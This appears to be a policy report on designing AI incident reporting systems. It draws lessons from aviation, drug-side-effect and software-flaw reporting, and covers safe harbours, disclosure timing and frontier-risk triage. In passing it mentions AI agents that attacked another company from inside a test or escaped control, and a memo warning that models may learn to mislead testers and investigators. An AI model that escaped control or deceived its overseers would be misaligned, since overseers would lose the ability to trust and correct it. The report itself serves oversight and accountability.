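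The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters and did not act in time. Local air traffic controllers had also recommended changes. An AI reporting hub could fail in the same way if it collected good reports but nobody had to respond to them. The case also shows why investigators should be independent. The board addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA, which would have been awkward for investigators who worked there.

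Parts of this model would transfer poorly to AI. NASA's system depends on the FAA's power to punish, because a promise to waive a suspension is valuable only to someone whose licence could be suspended. AI engineers don't need a licence, and US federal law doesn't require most developers to report incidents. Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but a report that 700 agents had attacked another company from inside a test would identify OpenAI without naming it.

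Even other transport industries have struggled to copy it. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies had joined NASA's similar system for railways by 2022. They add that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, while AI companies have almost no unions.

An AI incident would be easier to investigate than an airplane crash in one respect, because an investigator with access to the model can run the same test many times, while a crash can't be repeated.

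### What medicine misses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from drugs. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse reactions went unreported.

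A few reports can still be enough to reveal that a drug causes something rare, such as sudden liver failure in young adults. They are much less useful when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of its users were at an age when heart attacks are common, so their doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004, five years after approval, when a clinical trial revealed the risk. If a chatbot made suicide or bad investments slightly more common, the effect would be equally hard to detect from individual reports.

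One remedy is to make reporting compulsory. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems that covered New York's hospitals. A compulsory state system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national one received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The gap is so large that compulsion probably explains much of it, but the voluntary system was limited to events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

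Dixon and Frase also say New York's data led to new procedures that reduced operations on the wrong patient or body part from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, the fall could easily be due to chance.

AI regulators would have less power than the FDA. A drug company has a strong reason to cooperate with the FDA because it needs approval to sell its product, whereas a chatbot can be released without anyone's approval. The parents using the pharmacy's chatbot also may not know whose model it runs on, while a packet of pills names its manufacturer.

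People may not think of telling the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. Most complaints about the pharmacy's chatbot would probably go only to the pharmacy. Requiring the pharmacy to forward serious ones might do more good than opening another government website.

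### The software catalogue that nearly lost its funding

Since 1999, the CVE list has given each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a company in Brazil and a researcher in Poland know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the list with money from the US government. The list grew by about 40,000 flaws in 2024.

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE list of software vulnerabilities would expire the next day. Security teams worldwide relied on the list, but a single agency, CISA, could let the contract lapse. CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the list's board responded by announcing a foundation intended to make the list less dependent on one government.

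A shared AI registry could avoid this by taking funding from several governments and keeping enough in reserve to run for a year or two. Industry fees would also help if companies had to pay them regardless of the registry's findings.

The CVE list mainly identifies software flaws and doesn't include investigations of them. These are seldom needed, because the company that wrote the program can usually fix it. Wei and Heim point out that AI failures are harder to fix in the model itself. Publishing a flaw months before it can be fixed gives attackers more time to exploit it, so an AI catalogue would need stricter rules about what to publish and when.

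### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim's framework describes a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the danger must have developed, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The table applies the framework to the three industries, but combines the type of incident with how far the danger must have developed, and lists senders and receivers separately.

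| Choice | Aviation safety reports | Drug side effects | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning and enforcement | Coordinating repairs |
| Who reports | Mostly airline staff and private pilots | Mostly manufacturers, also doctors and patients | Researchers and software companies |
| Who receives | NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines | The regulator | MITRE and organisations authorised to issue numbers |
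| What is reportable | Unsafe events and conditions short of an accident | Suspected harm | Security flaws, whether or not anyone has used them |
| Compulsory | No | For manufacturers | Generally not |
| Identity | Removed | Hidden from the public | Reporter can choose to be named |
| What follows | Alerts, research and a public database | Warnings, new labels or withdrawal | A public entry |

Whether a reporting system is meant for learning or accountability influences most of the other choices about it. Fear of fines deters voluntary reports to a system meant for learning. Accountability requires names and evidence, as well as a legal duty to report, since the companies with the most to hide won't volunteer. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system.

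They also give a less obvious reason to keep a regulator out of voluntary reporting. Many reports of danger can make a regulator look incompetent, so it has some reason not to ask for them. An agency that doesn't regulate the industry has less reason to avoid such reports.

Requiring companies to report incidents can reduce harm as well as reveal it. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted stolen data if it was encrypted, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. An AI law would need equally careful wording, or a developer might avoid reporting an escaped agent by arguing that it had technically stayed within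 its instructions.

Separate reporting systems can easily multiply. The US government has at least 45 reporting requirements for cyber incidents, spread over 22 agencies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model, because it takes reports of incidents ranging from oil spills to railway accidents and forwards each to the right agency. An AI channel could do the same, but it would have to tell people before they submit a report whether it will go to a regulator. An engineer who thought she was reporting to a non-regulator such as NASA and then heard from a prosecutor would warn her colleagues not to use the channel.

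### Who could run it?

Dixon and Frase, writing for the research centre CSET, propose the broadest system for handling AI incidents. A central authority would set minimum requirements, which agencies responsible for health, transport and other fields could adapt. Companies would have to report some incidents and could choose to report others. The public could also submit reports. Dixon and Frase also want an independent investigation agency and suggest the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would save technical data about a model and its surroundings when something goes wrong.

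They cite a 2021 order from the US road safety regulator as evidence that mandatory reporting works. The order required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. The regulator recorded 522 crashes in about two years, compared with 42 it had investigated from 2016 to 2021. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because a full investigation takes far more work than filing a report, but the order probably did bring in a lot of new information.

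Two other plans would create a voluntary national hub at NIST, the US standards agency: Robusto's memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, and *Message Incoming* by Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists. Because Robusto worked on both, they are better counted as versions of one idea than as independent endorsements. The hub would accept reports of anything from discriminatory tenant screening to help with biological weapons. People could report confidentially, with only the hub's staff knowing their names, and employees who reported credible dangers would have legal protection against retaliation.

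The Federation's version adds a cost estimate of $10 million to $25 million a year. Contributors might see other people's reports sooner or in more detail if they let the hub share a redacted version of their own. Staff would follow up credible threats.

Both plans choose NIST because it knows the subject, works well with companies and does not regulate them. They also cite its experience with the National Vulnerability Database, which adds analysis to the CVE list. That experience is a weaker argument since 2024, when NIST fell far behind and left thousands of flaws waiting for analysis. The plans are also partly out of date. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published channels for reporting agent incidents, and a defence undersecretary is now designing the White House's system. Companies that want defence contracts may welcome the undersecretary's role, but a researcher with a complaint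 about a military supplier might not.

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum would have the best technical knowledge but the least independence. The best precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US electricity companies founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. It inspects members' plants and shares lessons among them. But it is backed by a federal regulator that can shut down a plant, and AI developers have no equivalent regulator.

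An investigation board modelled on the NTSB would be the most independent. It would need the power to demand logs, enter offices and use the model, which METR could do only with OpenAI's consent. Hiring would be its main difficulty, because few people can investigate a frontier model and AI companies pay them very well. If the board recruited only from those companies, its staff would often be investigating their friends.

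The international ideas in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* come from a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, not all of whom agreed with every recommendation. The report proposes shared incident databases and secure channels for cross-border cases, with national systems that can exchange data without being identical. It also identifies a serious mismatch between governments' AI safety institutes, which have technical experts but no enforcement power, and regulators, which have the power but lack the experts. The institutes can't simply take on enforcement, because developers might then stop giving them voluntary access.

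| Proposal | Expertise | Independence from developers | Funding | Legal power | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's federated system | Uneven across agencies | Good | Public, probably expensive | Strong, if Congress grants it | Fairly good, because several agencies share control |
| Voluntary hub at NIST (both versions) | Good, but with too few staff for a flood of reports | Fairly good | $10–25 million a year, if Congress keeps paying | Almost none | Moderate, because it depends on companies' goodwill |
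| Industry body | Excellent | Poor | Members' fees | Only what members accept | Poor |
| Investigation board | Would take years to build | Very good | Public, with a high cost per case | Could demand evidence but not order changes | Good, with strict rules on hiring |
| International exchange | Depends on its members | Good, but weaker towards governments | Contributions from many countries | None over companies | Mixed, because rich countries could dominate |

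If the United States could create only one of these now, the investigation board would probably be the best choice. Willing companies already have somewhere to send a report, but the Hugging Face case lacked someone who could demand the missing data and examine the parts that OpenAI had excluded. Because the board could investigate only incidents it knew about, developers would also need a legal duty to notify it of serious ones.

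International exchange can start small. Wei and Heim note that countries generally need a national reporting system before they can join the International Atomic Energy Agency's system. It makes sense to build national systems first for AI too, because a country that collects no reports has little to share.

### A frank report also helps a plaintiff

In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers (Fortune, 2026). Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, accusing the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). On 16 November, California sued over the attack on Hugging Face, which it calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards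 (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*). These are allegations, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

What OpenAI's employees knew could matter a great deal in all these cases. Plaintiffs can prove much more easily that a danger was foreseeable if an engineer described it in writing beforehand. The Florida Attorney General's complaint claims personal knowledge only of what the defendants said in public, and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but may not yet be able to prove. Once a case proceeds, the plaintiff can usually demand internal documents, and a candid report of a near miss could then become some of the best evidence against the company that wrote it.

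Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. They also cite a survey of health workers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

Disclosing a danger can also protect a company. Florida is suing partly under a law against deceptive trade practices, and it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger that it has announced. A warning that led to a repair also looks much better in court than one that managers ignored. So it is less clear that a company should follow legal advice to keep quiet, especially if it intends to fix the problem.

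The opposite extreme would be to make every report secret and unusable in court. In the pharmacy case, the sick child's mother could still prove that the chatbot gave the wrong dose. She might not be able to prove that the developer's staff knew about the problem before release, which could decide whether she wins.

US aviation law offers a compromise that AI could adopt. A statute, 49 U.S.C. section 1154(b), bars the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although federal rules let both sides use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could keep the investigators' opinion about the cause out of court but leave logs, test results and old emails available, so that a developer could not hide an embarrassing email by attaching it to an incident report.

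The mother would have to pay her own expert to analyse the logs, which is a real cost for a family facing a large company. The government could reduce that cost by giving injured people free access to the factual record. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the ban covers suits by states, since a state may want penalties or a change in conduct more than damages.

### Safe harbour for companies

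A safe harbour protects people or companies that report or investigate in good faith. The FAA (2009) offers one to airlines and manufacturers that disclose their own violations. It regards fines as a way to secure compliance, and forgoes them here because it thinks companies will find and correct more problems if they have a reason to look. To qualify, a company must generally report the violation before the FAA finds out, stop it immediately and make a lasting repair.

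Southwest Airlines showed how a company could abuse this. In March 2007 it disclosed that it had missed compulsory crack inspections on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for days. The written conditions were sensible, but an FAA supervisor who was too close to the airline didn't apply them and let the flights continue. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and the agency later proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

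An AI safe harbour would need similar conditions and an independent party to check that they are met. A developer should have to preserve its logs and warn the people affected before it gets any leniency. It should lose protection if it knew about the danger and did nothing, or if the same failure keeps happening. Otherwise, a company could file vague reports about every known weakness just to shield itself from penalties. Protection from fines should not cancel a victim's right to compensation.

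The White House task force's push to limit regulatory liability, like GovAI's proposal to try out safe harbours, would remove only part of developers' legal risk. A federal agency's promise of leniency does not stop a state or a private person from suing, and states brought the suits described above. Congress could make the promise more valuable by overriding state law, but that would remove some of the few penalties developers currently face, and their reports might be no more candid than before.

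The Future Society also recommends an antitrust safe harbour for companies that share incident details, near misses and ways to prevent them. This recommendation is easier to justify, provided the safe harbour excludes prices, release dates and other commercial plans.

### Safe harbour for outside researchers

Outsiders who test AI systems risk lawsuits and prosecution, as auditors complained to Ojewale and colleagues in interviews. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone testing a chatbot for racial bias, which isn't obviously a security problem.

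Developers can also stop a critic by closing her account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to commit not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. It suggests that developers could let universities or other independent reviewers help decide who qualifies, because a company that decides alone may favour researchers friendly to it.

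Some people would misuse this protection, for example by stealing a customer database and calling it research. Rules can exclude most such cases by requiring researchers to stop once they have shown a flaw exists, take no more data than they need, and never demand money for their silence.

Companies can abuse research programmes as well. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, had them sign confidentiality agreements and told neither the victims nor regulators. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief in 2022. A safe harbour for researchers should therefore never release a company from its duty to tell the people affected.

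### Who reads the reports, and when

Victims should hear first, because they may need to change passwords, warn patients or throw away medicine. They need to know what happened to them, but not how to repeat the incident. Investigators and regulators need the full report within days. Other developers need enough technical detail to find the same flaw, but not the name of the customer or employee involved.

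Confidentiality can leave officials uninformed too. After the attack on Hugging Face, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If a report reaches only one state, officials elsewhere may have to write letters and wait for answers. New York can share its confidential reports with other governments, which partly solves this problem.

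The two main compromises for informing the public are to publish aggregated reports and to delay publication. Aggregation suits frequent failures. A registry could report 4,000 complaints about medical advice, broken down by type of error and by product, without exposing any patient. Aggregation works badly for rare events such as escaped agents, which may be a problem for California's yearly summary.

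Delayed publication suits those rare cases better. The CERT Coordination Center normally discloses a software flaw 45 days after it receives a report, even if the company has not fixed it. An AI registry could set a similar deadline for naming the developer and describing the incident and the fix. It could withhold dangerous technical details for longer.

Companies could ask the registry for more time, as in Longpre and Appel's plan for a disclosure centre. The registry could publish how many extensions it grants and why, so that outsiders would notice if one developer kept getting them.

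## Where do present harms and frontier risks need different arrangements?

Present harms and frontier risks need different emergency teams, different remedies and different tests of dangerous capabilities. Reports of both can still go to one place, if its staff sort them into queues with different deadlines.

### Who notices, and what they can prove

An incident channel usually gets many reports of present harms, each of which proves little, but for a frontier risk it may depend on a single report from a company that has reasons not to send it.

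| | Typical present harm | Typical frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Common, with effects spread over many people | Rare, and concentrated in a few companies |
| Who notices first | The people affected, if they know that AI was involved | Developers' staff and the evaluators they let in |
| Evidence needed | Many similar cases, and a count of how many people used the system | Detailed logs, and access to the model so that experts can repeat the event |
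| Time to act | Often weeks, but hours if people are getting hurt | Hours or days |
| What the public can see | Nearly everything except personal details | What happened and who was responsible, but not how to repeat it |

Developers see many frontier risks first because they use their best models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

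A developer often can't see what happens after someone uses its model. Its staff may notice that the model helped someone with a chemical weapon and never learn whether that person built it. The police who find the weapon may not know that a model helped. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this detection asymmetry. They want three kinds of event to trigger an immediate warning, before anyone has confirmed harm: a model's help with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. Public health already works this way, since countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. A presentday harm such as a single rejected job application would not justify an international alert.

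Some cases don't fit the table. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. This was a present harm, but the alleged warning signs were in chats held by the developer, OpenAI. Families sued OpenAI in California, and by July the province was preparing its own lawsuit (AFP, 2026, *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*). The province sued in September, accusing OpenAI of failing to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

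Gomez and colleagues tested their reporting criteria on ten cases, including this one. It did not meet the criteria because the chatbot might have provided warning of the attack but did not cause it. Warnings about users probably need separate rules. A company with a billion users would also flag people who were writing fiction or venting, and a mistaken report could send armed police to somebody's home.

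The break-in at Hugging Face is an exception in the other direction, because the victim made the first public report. A channel open only to developers would have missed that report.

### Finding ten reports among 10,000

Suppose a common channel receives 10,000 reports in a year. Ten of them describe precursors of a catastrophe, meaning events that could lead to one if nobody intervenes. All the figures in this example are invented. An automatic filter catches 90% of the precursors and wrongly flags 5% of the other reports:

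10 × 0.9 = 9 precursors

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 other reports

9 / 509 ≈ 1.8%

More than 98% of the reports the filter flags are not precursors, despite its apparent accuracy, because other reports outnumber precursors 999 to 1. Staff might stop reading carefully after a few months of finding so few reports that matter for this purpose.

The channel can do better by sorting reports by sender and event type before anyone reads them. Suppose 200 reports come from frontier developers, their employees or their evaluators, or describe an event such as stolen weights. Staff read all 200, which contain eight of the ten precursors. A stricter filter checks the remaining 9,800. It catches half of the two precursors there and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other reports, so it flags one precursor and about 49 other reports.

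| Arrangement | Reports that staff read | Precursors they find |
|---|---|---|
| Common intake, one filter | About 509 | 9 |
| Common intake, sorted by reporter and type | About 250 | 9 |
| Separate frontier channel, no common intake | 200 | 8 |

Sorting the reports halves the amount staff have to read without losing any precursors, assuming staff recognise them. A separate channel takes the least work, but it sends the two precursors reported by outsiders to a complaints office, where nobody is looking for them. One might be a small company's report of a strange intrusion, which officials could have matched to a developer's report of a missing agent if they had seen both.

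The result depends on how many precursors come from unexpected places. If developers reported all ten, dropping the common intake would lose nothing. But a single missed precursor can matter a great deal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for events that noticeably raised the chance of damage to a reactor's core. It found 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

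The NRC's screening is also far more efficient than the hypothetical filter. In 2024, plant operators filed 165 reports. Analysts screened out 141, studied the other 24, and confirmed nine as precursors. Operators are trained specialists at a small number of similar plants, so almost every report comes from someone who knows what to look for. Hunter also lists a tenth precursor, a failed emergency generator that inspectors found and the operator had not reported, so even a good reporting channel needs inspections.

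A channel open to the public looks more like the CyberTipline, the US hotline for online child exploitation. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passed more than 53,000 of them, about one in 400, to the police as urgent. It identified these partly through alerts from the companies that sent the reports, which is a form of sorting by reporter.

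Sorting by type works only if the types are clear. NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports in 2025 as connected to generative AI, a label that covered both images made by AI and real images that a company found while building AI. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of these reports after finding suspected abuse images in AI training data, and its reports contained nothing that would help the police find an offender or a victim. According to a post from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, Amazon said that none of the 380,000 reports it sent in the first half of the year concerned AI-generated material.

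Someone also has to go back to the reports that nobody marked as urgent. The NRC admitted that its staff overlooked a 2023 event at a Missouri hospital until July 2025, although it was in their database, and they now plan frequent reviews. An AI channel should also review its reports frequently, with separate staff for the other 9,990. One of those reports may be from the mother of the sick child, and hers is urgent even though it does not concern a catastrophe.

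### The case for a separate security channel

Speed and secrecy are the best reasons to keep extreme threats out of a common system. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a separate legal system for these threats, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur break into a realistic computer system. If an amateur then broke into one with the model's help, the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours, even if the break-in did no damage. Officials could coordinate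 the emergency response, examine the model and require other developers to fix the same weakness.

This definition would cover near misses that California's law leaves out. It would make little sense for biased hiring, where nobody needs an answer within 24 hours and applicants should be able to read the findings.

But the proposal focuses on models that the public can use, so it would probably have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Ortega also accepts that customers and companies that build on a model may need a way to report incidents. Once they have one, the separate system will receive complaints about chatbots, and its staff will need somewhere to send them. The investigation and the emergency response can be separate, but the first few questions on the form might as well be the same.

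### Harms without an event

Some harms never produce an event that anyone could report. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for mild harms that continue across a large population with no clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. That came to around 500,000 people.

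Incident databases record very little harm of this kind. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimated that in 2025, chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with Americans. It found three individual cases for that year in the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates and general articles. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, so it could be badly wrong, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the true number would be about 40,000.

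The same estimates suggest that chatbots were becoming safer. About 2.4 million of 4 million relevant conversations (60%) went badly in 2024, compared with about 4 million of 12 million (a third) in 2025. The share fell by almost half, but total harm rose because many more people were using chatbots. Identifying both trends requires surveys and data from the developers, since individual reports could not have revealed them, however well they were combined.

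Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses pass a set level. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously and report any unusual rise. As a hypothetical example, suppose the agreed limit is 20 dangerous replies in every 10,000 conversations about mental health. If the rate stayed at 30 for two weeks, the developer would have to report it even if no user had complained.

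A limit like this can make existing harm seem acceptable. If the rate was already bad when measurement began and never got worse, it would never exceed the limit. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the limit and lower it as models improve. The companies would also have to measure the same thing. OpenAI has counted users with signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has counted conversations with "disempowerment potential", so their figures can't be added together.

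Other harms consist of many small events with the same cause. At the peak, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent each hour. Judged separately, each image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale. EU rules require banks to count related computer failures together, but California's law on frontier AI has no such provision.

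Harm can also build up in one person's life. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, recommends linking repeated incidents over time so that researchers can see cumulative effects on development. Its data don't yet identify in enough detail who was harmed. Linking the records would make them more useful but would create a sensitive file on a child, so the public version should leave the links out.

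Harm to a whole society may not appear in developers' data. Gomez and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered a group of Russian influence campaigns that used AI. They think even perfect sharing among developers would not have revealed the pattern. An AI incident channel can therefore be only one of several sources of information about such harms.

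### Open models and small deployers

Laws on frontier developers assume that a developer can see what its model does, but developers of open models often can't, because these models run on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang examined this gap in an October 2026 memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University.

A ten-person company could give an open model control of its clients' email and bank accounts, and the agent could misread an instruction and pay a criminal. The model's developer may never have heard of the company, and may have used too little computing power to fall under the law. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently an agent works, where people use it and which tools it has. They also want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, which here could include the company and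 whoever sold it the agent.

These criteria describe the danger better than a computing threshold does, but they are harder to apply. A developer knows roughly how many operations it used in training, but reasonable people can disagree about how independent an agent is. A rule could start with agents that can spend money or change other people's systems, since a small company can easily tell whether its agent does either.

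Getting small organisations to comply would still be difficult. When New York State asked its agencies to list how they use AI, only 13 of roughly 100 publicly reported a use that could directly affect the public, and several well-known programmes were missing (New York Focus, *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use*, 2026). Some agencies may have had nothing to list, but if a state struggles to get answers from its own offices, it will struggle more with thousands of small businesses. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Criminals who run open models at home won't report anything, so victims and the companies that host models will have to.

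The memo also warns that training by reward can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this, which is another reason for tamper-resistant logs. Its claim that no standards exist for AI incidents is now slightly out of date. Four days after the memo, the three federal agencies published their practices for AI agents, though they did not write them for a ten-person company.

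### Which parts to share

The parts of the infrastructure that handle information are the easiest to share. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), people investigating an agent's mistake need to know about its training and design as well as the conditions it was working in. Someone disputing a wage calculated by software also needs records, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* asks for these to be auditable and for a workable way to challenge errors. A common rule could require companies to keep both kinds of record and let different people read each.

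The same rules on honesty and independence can apply to all evaluators, even if some companies need much more evaluation than others. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require annual independent audits of large developers. Roughly five of the largest would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

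Tests of hazardous capabilities need more secrecy than tests for present harms. A US executive order, EO 14409, created a classified assessment of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Government agencies run it internally and choose the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* calls for published criteria for choosing these partners. The government could publish the criteria without revealing any test questions.

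Individuals need a decision about their own case. The New York State Senate (2026) heard about a class action that accuses the software company Workday of discrimination in screening résumés. Improving the model later won't compensate applicants it has already rejected. NCMEC's Take It Down service helps people whose explicit images from childhood may be circulating online. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions asking for the removal of over 273,000 images and videos. These people need the material removed whether or not anyone investigates any software involved.

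Emergencies need people with the authority to act at once. The Future Society notes that no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, argues that cybersecurity teams' procedures can bring in the wrong people. For example, if a chatbot teaches someone to make a biological weapon, nobody has broken into a computer. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends making comprehensive plans in advance.

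| Component | Placement | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for models and incidents | Shared | Officials can match a victim's report to a developer's | People modify open models, so one name may cover many different systems |
| Log preservation | Shared, with separate access | The same records can support a lawsuit and an investigation of an escaped agent | Keeping private conversations for longer puts users at risk |
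| Intake | Shared, with separate access | People who report a problem often can't tell which kind of risk it is | Thousands of complaints could bury the most important report |
| Evaluator standards | Shared | Every evaluator should disclose its methods, funding and conflicts of interest | An expert on hiring bias may know nothing about viruses, so a common standard could certify the wrong skills |
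| Researcher protection | Shared | People who test for bias and people who test for security flaws both risk lawsuits and closed accounts | Someone seeking weapons instructions could pose as a researcher |
| Hazardous-capability tests | Separate | The questions and detailed results could help an attacker | Outsiders can't check secret tests, and officials could favour certain companies |
| Remedies for individuals | Separate | A person needs compensation, a correction or the removal of an image | Developers may never learn from cases that courts and complaints offices settle |
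| Emergency response | Separate | A team must be on call with the power to isolate systems | A team that rarely faces a real emergency may lose its skills and miss early signs in ordinary reports |
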